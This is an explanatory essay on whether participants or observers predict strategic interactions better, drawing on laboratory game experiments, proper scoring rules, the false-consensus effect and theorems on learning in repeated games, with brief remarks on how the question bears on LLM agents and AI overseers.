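# Do participants or observers predict a strategic interaction better, and which should AI emulate?

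## Participants, observers and how forecasts are scored

In a strategic interaction, each party's result depends on what the others do, as in a price war or a wage negotiation. Participants have to guess one another's next moves, and observers often have reason to guess too. Economists and psychologists have compared the two groups mostly in small laboratory games, where they can record every guess and pay for accuracy.

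One such game ran at New York University between 1997 and 2000. Pairs of undergraduates chose Green or Red at computers 60 times, always against the same opponent. Before each choice, both players wrote down how likely the other was to pick each colour. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, paid the 28 students in this version of the experiment both for their results in the game and for the accuracy of these predictions. Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, later replayed stretches of the same matches to students at Princeton, who acted as observers. Each observer saw the first five rounds, stated a probability for one player's sixth move, learned what that player had done, and continued this way through the tenth round.

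The New York students were participants, forecasters who also choose moves in the interaction and gain or lose depending on its result. The Princeton students were observers, forecasters who see some or all of the interaction but make no moves in it.

### The game and its equilibrium

A payoff table lists what each player earns for every combination of moves. In this game's table, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

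| | Column player: Green | Column player: Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Row player: Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to 8, so whatever one player gains the other loses. The row player wants the colours to match and the column player wants them to differ. No pair of definite choices is stable. If both choose Green, the column player does better by switching to Red, then the row player does better by switching to Red too, and the switching continues through all four cells. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This game has one only in mixed strategies, meaning that the players choose among their moves with fixed probabilities.

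Suppose the column player picks Green with probability q. The row player then expects 6q + 3(1 − q) points from Green and 3q + 5(1 − q) from Red. These expected scores are equal when q = 0.4. At any other value, the row player prefers one colour, which the column player could exploit. The same calculation from the column player's side also gives 0.4, so in equilibrium each picks Green 40 per cent of the time and Red 60 per cent. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory*, each player's mix leaves the other indifferent in this way in every mixed equilibrium, and John Nash proved that every game meeting certain conditions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

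Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat a mixed strategy as a conjecture about what a player will do, so the player need not randomise. The 40 per cent is the probability that the other player attaches to Green. They show that in a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know each other to be rational and know each other's conjectures, those conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is then a pair of forecasts, and an experiment can test whether real players forecast that well.

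### What separates the two roles

A New York player and a Princeton observer differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, and whether they can change the result. Any of these differences could explain a gap in their accuracy.

In these two experiments, the player and the observer both have the payoff table and the moves so far, so their record (the past moves, messages and logs available to a forecaster) is nearly the same. The player also knows their own next move and the reason for it. Outside the laboratory, either forecaster may know much more than the other. For example, a negotiator hears the other side's tone of voice, while an analyst may have the transcripts of a hundred earlier negotiations.

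Paying players both to play and to forecast can distort their play and their forecasts. The New York players earned about $15 on average from the game and could earn at most $6 from forecasting. Nyarko and Schotter kept the forecasting payment small because two players might otherwise settle into a fixed pattern and collect money for predicting it perfectly. Even small payments can encourage hedging, which Schotter and Trevino (2013) discuss in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*. For example, a row player who has chosen Green gets 6 points if the opponent picks Green and only 3 if the opponent picks Red. By overstating the chance of Red, this player earns more from forecasting when the game goes badly. The reported probability then misstates the player's belief, which may itself be sound. Kadane and Winkler (1988, later reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld) made the general point that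 a stake in an event can shift the probability a forecaster reports, even under a payment rule designed for honesty. They therefore set a "no-stakes condition", which observers of a replay meet and players do not.

Players can also influence the behavior they are forecasting. A player who sticks to Green for several rounds can draw the opponent into a predictable reply, and so make a forecast come true. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that merely asking for forecasts could alter the course of a similar repeated game, though only for the type of player who faced a strong asymmetry in payoffs. Hyndman, Ehrblatt and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Formation*, avoided the problem by recruiting spectators who made predictions and never played.

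The three differences don't always occur together. A gambler betting on a match has a stake in the result but doesn't play. A retired negotiator reading a transcript has experience of negotiating but has no stake in the outcome and can't change it. An overseer is an observer who may also act on the forecast, for example by stopping an agent, and so can change how the game ends without making a move in it. This makes an overseer's forecasts awkward to score, because an overseer who steps in may never learn whether the forecast was right.

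### What a forecast can be about

The Princeton observers forecast one player's next move. A forecaster might instead have to predict the joint outcome, which is one of four possible pairs of moves. Separate probabilities for each player aren't enough for this. If each picks Green 40 per cent of the time and they choose independently, both will pick it in 16 per cent of rounds, but if their choices have become correlated, both may pick it far more or far less often.

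In other studies, the target is the share of a population that will choose a move. In the rounds that the Princeton observers had to forecast, column players chose Green 55.7 per cent of the time. Someone could predict that share exactly and still have almost no idea what a particular column player would do in round seven. Success at predicting one target is therefore weak evidence of success at predicting the others. Long contact with a single opponent seems most likely to help with predicting that opponent's next move, while broad knowledge of how people play should help most with predicting the share.

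### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, write b for the stated probability of a move and let I be 1 if that move happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss adds up the squared gaps over all the possible moves and halves the total:

½ Σ (b − I)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong move scores 1. Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The original version didn't include the factor of one half, so it ran from 0 to 2.

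The natural baseline is the uniform forecast, which gives every possible move the same probability and requires no knowledge. Whichever move is played, its Brier loss is ½(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25 with two possible moves and ½((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) = 0.333 with three. A loss of 0.30 is therefore worse than the baseline in a two-move game but better in a three-move game. Nyarko and Schotter's players did worse than the baseline in a two-move game. A perfect forecast paid ten cents a round, or $6 over the match, and they averaged $4.26, which corresponds to a Brier loss of 0.29. Forecasting 50/50 every round would have earned them $4.50.

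Hyndman and colleagues report a hit rate instead. In their three-move games, this is roughly the share of rounds in which the forecaster gave the move that was played a probability above one third. They assign a uniform forecast a hit rate of one third, which happens to equal its Brier loss, but better forecasts have higher hit rates and lower Brier losses.

The logarithmic rule gives a forecast a penalty of −ln b, where b is the probability it assigned to the move that happened. A uniform forecast receives a penalty of 0.693 with two possible moves and 1.099 with three. The penalty is infinite if the forecast assigned zero probability to the move that happened, so Palfrey and Wang accepted only forecasts from 10 to 90 per cent.

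Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed such rules into a general method of assessing forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. A linear rule, under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration instead. If an observer believes that Red has a 60 per cent chance, an honest report scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while claiming that Red is certain scores 0.60.

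| Reported chance of Red (true belief 0.6) | Expected linear payment | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.778 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | infinite |

The linear payment keeps rising as forecasters exaggerate, while both losses are lowest when they report their beliefs honestly. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that the linear rule is improper despite its intuitive appeal. A study that pays forecasters by this rule will make them look overconfident even when their beliefs are sound.

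Proper rules guarantee honest reports only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the average payment. Under the Brier rule, a report of 50/50 earns three quarters of the maximum whatever happens, so a cautious person may shade their report towards it. Schotter and Trevino describe a fix by Hossain and Okui, in which the loss sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the number exceeds the loss, so a loss of 0.29 leaves a 71 per cent chance of winning. Because there is only one prize, even a very cautious forecaster does best by maximising the chance of winning it, which means reporting honestly.

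### Unavoidable loss and the forecaster's error

With two possible outcomes, the expected Brier loss splits into two parts. Let p be the probability that the forecaster's information supports for some move, and r the probability that the forecaster reports. The loss is (1 − r)² if the move happens and r² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

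No report r can reduce the p(1 − p) term. The remainder, (r − p)², is the forecaster's error, which is zero when r = p. Gneiting and Raftery derive a corresponding split for proper scoring rules in general.

Brier's example of ten rain forecasts illustrates both parts of the loss. It rained three times. A forecaster who said 30 per cent each time would have lost 0.21 on the halved scale, which is 0.3 × 0.7 with no added error. A constant 20 per cent would have lost 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the error, (0.2 − 0.3)². The actual forecasts varied and lost only about 0.095. They could get below 0.21 because p depends on what the forecaster knows and is not a fixed property of the weather. Someone who can tell a threatening sky from a clear one works with probabilities nearer to 0 and 1, where p(1 − p) is small.

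A participant can have better information than an observer and still predict no better. Suppose an observer's record supports a 60 per cent chance of Red in every round, which gives an unavoidable loss of 0.24. A participant notices a sign, perhaps how long the opponent takes to choose, that divides the rounds into two equal groups, with a 90 per cent chance of Red in one and 30 per cent in the other. The participant's unavoidable loss falls to 0.15 on average. If hope or hedging then pushes each stated belief 0.3 away from the correct probability, the error adds 0.09 to the loss and cancels the participant's advantage.

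The split also limits what we can learn from the Green and Red game. Against an opponent who mixes 40/60 regardless of earlier play, the best possible forecast loses 0.24 on average and the uniform forecast loses 0.25. A skilled forecaster can therefore beat the uniform forecast by only 0.01, but a poor one can trail it by much more. Palfrey and Wang suggest repeating the work in games with more lopsided probabilities.

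A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 30 per cent of the moves given a 30 per cent chance should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, so nobody can judge calibration from one prediction about one negotiation. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. One who gave the column players a 56 per cent chance of Green in every round would have been almost perfectly calibrated but would have had a loss of about 0.247 a round, barely less than the uniform forecast. Gneiting and Raftery therefore pair calibration with sharpness, which is how much a forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes. The best forecaster makes forecasts as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

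### Why the question arises for AI

An LLM agent is a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) that takes actions over several steps, often with tools or other agents. Such agents now work in teams, where the result of one agent's move depends on what the others do, and the people who run them need to predict what will happen. A person is usually either a participant in a negotiation or an observer of it, but a developer can put copies of the same model in both roles. The developer can also decide what record each copy receives, whether its training rewards the result of the interaction, and whether it can intervene. Choosing a role is therefore part of designing an AI system, including any AI overseer.

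Some argue that participants predict better because contact and private knowledge give them evidence that observers lack. Others favour observers, who have no stake to bias their judgement and can follow every side at once. A third view is that the role matters less than the record available to the forecaster and the method used to turn it into a probability.

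## Why a participant might predict better

The case for participants starts with what they know and observers don't. A player knows their own next move, which is half of the joint outcome. In a game with two moves each, a uniform forecast over the four possible pairs has a Brier loss of 0.375. A player who knows their own move, and nothing at all about the opponent's, has only two pairs left to consider and loses 0.25. The player may also know how much they are willing to concede, or what the two sides said in private. If the opponent is reacting to any of this, it helps to predict the opponent as well. (Whether language models have comparable knowledge of themselves needs its own evidence.)

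Participants can also run experiments. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who wonders whether the opponent will retaliate can defect once and find out, while an observer has to wait for a player to try it. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in *Social Dilemmas* (1980) that two people who play repeatedly can punish each other's defections and reward each other's cooperation. With more players this control weakens, because nobody can aim a reply at one person. Experiments should therefore help most when the same two parties keep meeting. An observer with a full record also sees the result of each experiment, so the participant's advantage is choosing which experiments to run and noticing signals in conversation that the record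 leaves out.

Participants also have a reason to think hard, because a wrong guess leaves them worse off. An observer may have no such reason unless somebody pays for accuracy.

### One's own choice as evidence

Before anyone else moves, a participant can already observe one choice, their own. Projection means using that choice as evidence of what others will choose. Ross, Greene and House treated projection as a bias in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). In one of their studies, described by Pelham for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they asked students to carry a sign around campus. Those who agreed believed that a clear majority of students would agree, and those who refused believed that a clear majority would refuse, so at least one group was wrong.

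Dawes replied in 1989 that the two groups had different evidence, so they had reason to disagree. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains the argument with an urn of unknown contents. Someone who has drawn a blue chip should expect more blue chips in the urn than someone who has drawn nothing.

To put numbers on this, suppose that some unknown share of a population cooperates. A uniform prior treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After seeing k cooperators among n people, a forecaster who follows Bayes's rule should expect a share of

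(k + 1) / (n + 2).

An observer who has seen nobody has k = 0 and n = 0, and expects 1/2. A cooperator who counts their own choice as a sample of one has k = 1 and n = 1, and expects 2/3. A defector who does the same has k = 0 and n = 1, and expects 1/3.

| Record of other people | Observer expects | Cooperator expects | Defector expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody seen | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 of 2 cooperated | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
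| 10 of 20 cooperated | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

With no record, projection cuts the expected Brier loss on the next person's move from 0.25 to 0.222. After a record of 10 cooperators among 20 people, it cuts the loss by only about 0.0005. Projection is therefore most useful when the record is short, such as at the start of an interaction between strangers.

Even then, projection doesn't help in every population. If exactly half of the people cooperate, the observer's estimate of 1/2 is exactly right and every player is off by one sixth. If 90 per cent cooperate, nine players in ten estimate 2/3 and the tenth estimates 1/3, so their average squared error is about 0.08, compared with 0.16 for the observer. Under these assumptions, projecting players estimate the share better than observers only when fewer than about 30 per cent or more than about 70 per cent cooperate.

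Forecasters who expect people to be alike should rely more on their own choices to predict what others will do. If a population is equally likely to contain 90 per cent cooperators or 10 per cent, a participant who cooperates should raise their estimate of the share of cooperators from 50 to 82 per cent. Copies of a single language model, given the same instructions, may well form a population like this, where most members make the same choice.

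The argument holds only if the forecaster and the others face the same choice. In the Green and Red game, the two players have opposite aims, so a row player who picks Green learns little about the column player. Observers can also project, by asking themselves what they would do or by acting out the parties' roles, and count the answer as a sample of one. That answer may be weaker evidence than a real choice because the observer has nothing at stake.

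### What players expected in a commons dilemma

In a commons dilemma, the person who makes a selfish choice keeps the gain, and the whole group shares the harm. *The Commons Dilemma Game* (Dawes, 1973) borrows an example from 1833. Ten people each graze a 1,000-pound bull on a shared pasture, and an eleventh bull would reduce every animal to 900 pounds. Whoever adds it gains 800 pounds, while the group's total weight falls by 100 pounds.

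Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior*, turned this structure into a game for groups of eight, played once for real money. Each player received $2.50 if all eight cooperated and nothing if all eight defected. A lone defector would get $10.50 and leave the other seven with $1.00 each. The groups differed in what the players could say to one another beforehand:

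| Before choosing, the group | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Could not communicate | 30% |
| Talked for ten minutes about an unrelated topic | 32% |
| Discussed the dilemma | 72% |
| Discussed it, then each made a public commitment | 71% |

The researchers also asked players what they expected the others to do. According to *Social Dilemmas*, cooperators expected much more cooperation than defectors did, and two other experiments from the 1970s found the same. Projection would produce this pattern. Defectors predicted more accurately how many people would cooperate, but projection alone would give them that advantage only where most people defected, as in the first two kinds of group.

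Defectors were no better than cooperators, however, at predicting which individuals would cooperate, and players in general did very poorly. In Dawes's comparison with coin tosses, someone who calls heads half the time gets the overall rate exactly right but is correct no more often than someone who calls heads every time.

This result counts against two parts of the case for participants. The players had reason to think hard. Some became tearful or furious, and some asked to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had double-crossed them. Many had also spent ten minutes face to face with the people they were judging. In the groups that required a public commitment, every player promised to cooperate, so the promises could not help anyone identify the 29 per cent who would break them.

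### Separating projection from strategic reasoning

Players' expectations in these games could also shape their choices, rather than the reverse. Someone who fears that others will defect may defect to avoid being exploited. In that case the expectation came first, and the player did not use their own choice as evidence of what others would do.

In *Isn't everyone like me?*, Rubinstein and Salant (2016) show that a prisoner's dilemma can't separate the two explanations. They had 184 people play one and rank its four outcomes. Mutual cooperation came first and being exploited came last for 36 per cent of the players, who therefore have good reason to cooperate when they expect cooperation, whether or not they project. Another 39 per cent ranked the outcomes by their own payoff. Defection is best for them whatever they expect, so no belief they report can conflict with their choice.

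Rubinstein and Salant therefore built a game in which projection and strategic reasoning lead to opposite predictions. Each player chooses A or B, with the player's own payoff listed first.

| | Opponent: A | Opponent: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player: A** | 30, 30 | 30, 70 |
| **Player: B** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

A pays 30 for certain. B pays 70 if the opponent chooses A and nothing otherwise, so B becomes more attractive as the opponent becomes more likely to choose A. A player who cares only about the average payoff should switch to B once the chance that the opponent chooses A exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A more cautious player would need a higher chance before switching. If players reason this way, those who choose A should think their opponent is less likely to choose A than those who choose B do.

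Rubinstein and Salant found the opposite. They recruited current and former students in many countries, nearly all of whom had taken a game theory course, and kept 547 responses. They concentrated on the 74 per cent whose rankings of the outcomes showed that they put their own payoff first. When these players chose before stating a belief, those who picked A expected, on average, 60.4 per cent of people to pick A, and those who picked B expected 46.3 per cent. When they stated the belief first, the averages were 58.7 and 51.0 per cent. This pattern is good evidence that people project in games, because strategic reasoning can't produce it.

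It also shows that projection helps players who are in the majority. The published counts imply that between 57 and 69 per cent of the 547 participants chose A, and the average estimate from players who chose A fell within that range. Players who chose B projected too, and underestimated the share who chose A.

The gap was smaller when players stated their beliefs first, which suggests that choosing strengthens projection. However, FORRT's *False Consensus Effect*, an entry from a research-training organisation, cites a 1985 meta-analysis that found the effect was no larger when people chose before estimating.

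Projection also appears when people move in turn. *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2009) reports an experiment in which each person played both first and second mover. Those who cooperated as second mover tended to expect more cooperation from other second movers, and most people chose the best first move given their beliefs. A negotiator who has worked for both buyers and sellers could similarly use their experience in the other side's role to predict what that side will do.

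All this may apply more to forecasts of a population than of one opponent, because Rubinstein and Salant asked about several hundred players at once. Bauer and Wolff (2018), in *Biases in Beliefs*, found that people project when they think about everybody else or an unspecified other person, but that the processes involved depend on how people reason about their beliefs.

### When projection becomes an error

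Dawes's argument justifies only limited projection, and people tend to project more than that. Krueger and Clement had 122 students say whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, and then estimate how many adults would agree. On average, students overestimated agreement more on the statements they had endorsed themselves, with a correlation of 0.16. The researchers tried warning students about the bias, showing them the true percentage after each estimate, and doing both, but none of these reliably reduced it.

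In a second experiment, students could see another person's answer. A stranger's answer is about as informative as one's own for estimating what a population thinks, but the students' estimates depended more on their own. In a third experiment, the bias persisted even when students saw the unanimous answers of 20 randomly chosen people. Under a uniform prior, a person who agreed with those 20 should expect 96 per cent of the population to agree with them too, and a person who disagreed should expect 91 per cent, so a person's own answer should make little difference.

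These experiments involved no strategic interaction, but a player who makes the same mistake can easily predict worse than an observer. For the cooperator who has seen 10 of 20 people cooperate, the correct estimate is 0.52. Ignoring the record and sticking to 2/3 adds 0.021 to the player's Brier loss, roughly forty times the reduction from the extra observation.

Projection also can't correct a mistake that most people share. Molnar and Heintz studied a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to pass to another. They let the receivers take a sure amount instead, and inferred from these decisions how much generosity they expected. The receivers' predictions followed their own choices, but they still underestimated generosity overall.

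A player may still benefit from projection. *A "Cognitive Miser" Theory of Cooperators Advantage* (Orbell and Dawes, 1991) models people who can decline to play, and who decide by assuming that a potential partner will choose as they would. Cooperators then offer to play more often, and other cooperators are more likely to accept. Cooperators can therefore do better than defectors without being able to recognise one another, so a participant's good results are weak evidence of good forecasts.

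### Whether a role can sharpen reasoning

The claim that participants think harder has some experimental support from Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*. They randomly assigned people to be player 1 or player 2 in a series of games with this payoff table, again with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
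| **Player 1: Down** | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Player 1 wants to land on Up–Left or Down–Right, and player 2 wants to avoid both. Friedman and Ward used six values of X. Player 2's possible prize is always 20, while player 1's two possible prizes can differ greatly. Everyone saw the same games, chose moves and stated beliefs. Nobody learned any results during the experiment.

When X is large, Up looks tempting to player 1. But in equilibrium, player 1 chooses Up half the time whatever X is, and player 2 chooses Left with probability 20/(20 + X). If X is 80, player 2 chooses Left only 20 per cent of the time, which removes the attraction of Up.

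Participants playing as player 2 expected player 1 to choose Up overwhelmingly when X was large and Down when it was small, but player 1's actual choices stayed fairly close to even. Participants playing as player 1 predicted much better, and their beliefs about player 2 were only slightly too close to 50/50. Friedman and Ward's explanation is that player 2 reasoned only that player 1 would go for the big prize, while player 1 anticipated that reasoning.

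The researchers checked this with a separate set of games that a player can solve by ruling out moves that are worse whatever the opponent does. Everyone faced the same decisions in these games, yet the people who had been player 1 showed much more sophisticated reasoning. Roles had been assigned at random, so the experience of being player 1 probably caused the difference. Playing a role can apparently teach someone to think further ahead, including in other problems.

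This experiment doesn't show that participants predict better than observers, because everyone in it was a player. Player 2 also took part but forecast badly, so taking part can't be enough to predict well. The players differed in which payoffs they had to think through, and an observer can study those payoffs too. Each player also forecast the other, so the gap in their accuracy may partly reflect whose behavior was easier to predict. A direct test would randomly assign a third group to watch the same games and earn money only for forecasting.

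Forecasting might also help such observers. Ward (2019), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, reports from the same project that asking players to state their beliefs made their moves more sophisticated. If stating a forecast makes people reason more carefully, an observer could benefit without playing.

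## Why an observer might predict better

An observer has no earlier choice to defend. A negotiator who has just made a concession may want to believe that the other side will return it, because otherwise the concession was a mistake. In Rubinstein and Salant's game, the gap between the two groups' forecasts was wider when players chose first. Either self-justification or projection could explain this, but in both cases the choice seems to have affected the forecast. An observer also has no stake in the outcome, and studies of bargaining and prediction markets have measured how much a stake shifts a forecast.

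Observers can also give both sides equal attention. A player has to put some effort into choosing their own next move, while an observer can focus entirely on the forecast and compare how each side responds to the other.

### Averaging several observers

Any number of people can watch a game, and somebody can average their forecasts. Suppose several observers state probabilities b for a move, and their average is b̄. As before, I is 1 if the move happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

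(b̄ − I)² = average of (b − I)² − average of (b − b̄)².

When loss is measured by squared error, the loss of the averaged forecast equals the observers' average loss minus the variance of their forecasts. The averaged forecast therefore never does worse than the observers do on average, and it does better whenever they disagree. If three observers give Red a 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance and Red happens, their average loss is 0.117, while their averaged forecast of 70 per cent has a loss of 0.09, which is 0.027 lower. The difference is the same if Red doesn't happen.

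The best single observer may beat the average of several observers' predictions, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be. Averaging helps more when the observers make different mistakes. If nine observers each miss the correct probability by about 0.3 in unrelated directions, averaging cuts the expected squared error from about 0.09 to 0.01, but the error stays at about 0.09 if all nine misread the transcript in the same way.

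Two opponents can't easily pool their forecasts, because each would have to tell the other what they expected, and either might then want to change their move.

### A pattern that players leave alone

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

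Suppose each player keeps a tally of the opponent's past moves, treats the proportions as probabilities for the next round, and picks the better reply. Economists call this fictitious play. If each tally starts with half an imaginary head to break the tie, the first 28 rounds go like this:

| Player | Moves in order |
|---|---|
| Matcher | 1 head, 5 tails, 9 heads, 13 tails |
| Mismatcher | 3 tails, 7 heads, 11 tails, 7 heads |

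The players' runs of the same move keep getting longer. From round 2 onwards, an observer who expects both players to repeat their last move predicts each of them correctly in 24 of 27 rounds. The matcher's best guess about the opponent's move is right in only 12 of the 28 rounds, and the mismatcher's is right in 16. The players' forecasts drift towards 50/50, although neither player ever randomises.

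Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, describes this failure and notes that in some larger games, play cycles in ways that are obvious to an outside analyst but that the players never detect. The players could look for runs too, but acting on one would end it. A matcher who spotted the mismatcher's run of heads would start playing heads, and an equally alert mismatcher would then switch to tails. An observer can use the run in a forecast without ending it.

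### When players learn to predict each other

The general question is whether players who respond as well as they can to their forecasts can also forecast correctly. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which they can. A strategy here is a complete plan that fixes what a player will do, or with what probabilities, after every possible history. The conditions are:

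- The players repeat the same game forever and see all past moves.
- Each player knows their own payoffs and values later payoffs less than earlier ones.
- Each player starts with a prior over the opponents' strategies, treats the opponents as independent of one another, and updates by Bayes's rule.
- Each player plays a best response to these beliefs.
- Any course of play that has a positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has a positive probability under each player's beliefs.

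A prior satisfies the last condition if it contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some weight, however small, to the strategies the opponents actually use. Under these conditions, each player's probabilities for future play approach the true ones, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Predicting well here means knowing the odds, so 50/50 is a perfect forecast against an opponent who tosses a fair coin.

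A grain of truth is enough because a forecaster who gives the true strategy a prior weight of w gives every sequence of moves at least w times its true probability. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster's total penalty can then exceed that of someone who knew the strategy by at most ln(1/w), however long the game lasts, so the average extra penalty per round shrinks towards zero.

In an example from Nachbar, a player considers three strategies for the opponent in matching pennies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss each round. If the player thinks them equally likely and the opponent always plays heads, the player gives a second head a probability of 0.83 after seeing one, and a sixth head a probability of 0.985 after seeing five. The player's total penalty never exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10, which is less than the penalty for guessing 50/50 for two rounds.

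### How best responses undo the beliefs

Now suppose both players hold these beliefs and respond to them. After seeing one head, the matcher should play heads from then on and the mismatcher should play tails. If both open with heads, they do this from round 2.

The matcher has then seen a head followed by a tail, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the coin toss. The matcher therefore forecasts 50/50 for the rest of the game, while the mismatcher plays tails every round and wins. The matcher has no reason to switch from heads, because both moves seem equally good against a fair coin. The prior contained no grain of truth, since the mismatcher's actual plan (play the opposite of the matcher's first move forever) was not one of the three strategies.

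The obvious repair is to add this plan to the list. But players who consider a longer list have more to learn and respond to, so their best responses become more complicated too. Nachbar proved that no reasonable list escapes the problem. The theorem covers two players who repeat a game forever, know its payoffs and best respond to their beliefs. Neither player has a weakly dominant move, which is a move at least as good as any alternative whatever the opponent does. Nachbar calls the strategies on the list "conventional" and requires the list to be neutral in five ways:

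- It doesn't depend on the payoffs.
- It treats the two players alike, and it treats the names of the moves alike.
- If it includes a strategy, it also includes trivial variants, such as the same plan with heads and tails swapped.
- Giving a player more moves never removes strategies from that player's list.
- For every strategy that randomises, it includes a deterministic one that always makes a move the randomising strategy might have made.

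A list of all the strategies that some finite computer program can carry out meets these requirements. When they are met, no belief lets a player both learn to predict play whenever both sides use conventional strategies and find a best response that is itself conventional. This holds for whichever player has fewer moves, and for both if they have equally many. The result generally requires the players to be impatient enough, but in matching pennies it holds for any degree of patience.

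Matching pennies also shows why. Because the list is neutral, for any deterministic strategy on the matcher's list, the mismatcher's list includes a plan that does the opposite in every round. The matcher would lose a point each time against that plan. A matcher able to learn the plan would eventually foresee these losses and could avoid them by tossing a coin, which breaks even on average. The deterministic strategy therefore can't be a best response to beliefs that let the matcher learn the plan. A randomised strategy can't be one either, because it is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it mixes is one too.

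Nachbar (1997), the published version, states the consequence that each player chooses a strategy the opponent was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003) generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

Nachbar claims only that nobody can rule out failure, not that players must fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, also argues that the theorem's learning requirement is too strong, because players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every conventional strategy. Under this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players want to make compatible choices. The conflict looks most serious where one player gains from being unpredictable to the other.

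### Rational players with private payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) proved a stronger result for such games, without restricting the players' initial beliefs. They start with a two-player game that has finitely many moves and in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every Nash equilibrium of this game must give every move a positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous range. Both players know how these amounts are drawn, but each sees only their own payoffs. The players then repeat the game forever, maximise their expected discounted payoffs after every history, and learn only from the moves they observe.

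If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every set of payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. Here, a player learns to predict if the average squared gap between their forecasts and the opponent's intended probabilities goes to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

The simplest case is matching pennies between players who care only about the current round. If the matcher is confident that the mismatcher will play tails, the matcher will certainly play tails too. A mismatcher who predicts well foresees this and plays heads, which makes the matcher's forecast wrong. The players can't both predict correctly if both moves are certain, so at least one of them must intend to randomise.

 

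A rational player randomises only when both moves have the same expected payoff. Suppose the mismatcher's prize for playing tails against heads is 1.03 points and the other payoffs remain 1 or −1. If p is the probability that the matcher plays heads, the mismatcher expects 1 − 2p from heads and 1.03p − (1 − p) = 2.03p − 1 from tails. These are equal only when p = 2/4.03, or about 0.4963. The mismatcher's forecast of p depends on past moves, and only finitely many histories are possible by any given round. Since the prize is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that a forecast ever equals the required value is zero. The mismatcher therefore never randomises, and by the same argument neither does the matcher, so at least one of them forecasts badly in every round.

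Patient players are harder to analyse because they may accept a loss now to gain later. Foster and Young show that if both players predicted well, they would eventually both have to randomise for many rounds in a row. That again requires exact ties, which almost no set of payoffs produces.

The result assumes strict rationality, so it doesn't apply to a player who tosses a coin when two moves are nearly equally good. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players of this kind, who choose nearly best replies and replace a hypothesis about their opponents when recent moves contradict it. The theorem also concerns the long run. The New York students' loss of 0.29 in the Green and Red game fits the idea that opponents struggle to predict each other, but ordinary mistakes over 60 rounds could also produce it.

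### What an observer escapes

An observer's forecast doesn't determine anyone's move. If the players can't see it, their strategies stay the same whatever the observer believes, and the circularity disappears. The calculation behind the grain of truth still applies, because it doesn't require the forecaster to be a player. The observer's prior has to include the players' strategies, but not a best response of the observer's own.

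An observer can therefore think one step further than both players, which the players can't both do to each other. If the players' best responses fall outside the list of strategies they consider, the observer can use a longer list that includes those responses. But the extra step may take a lot of computation. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about.

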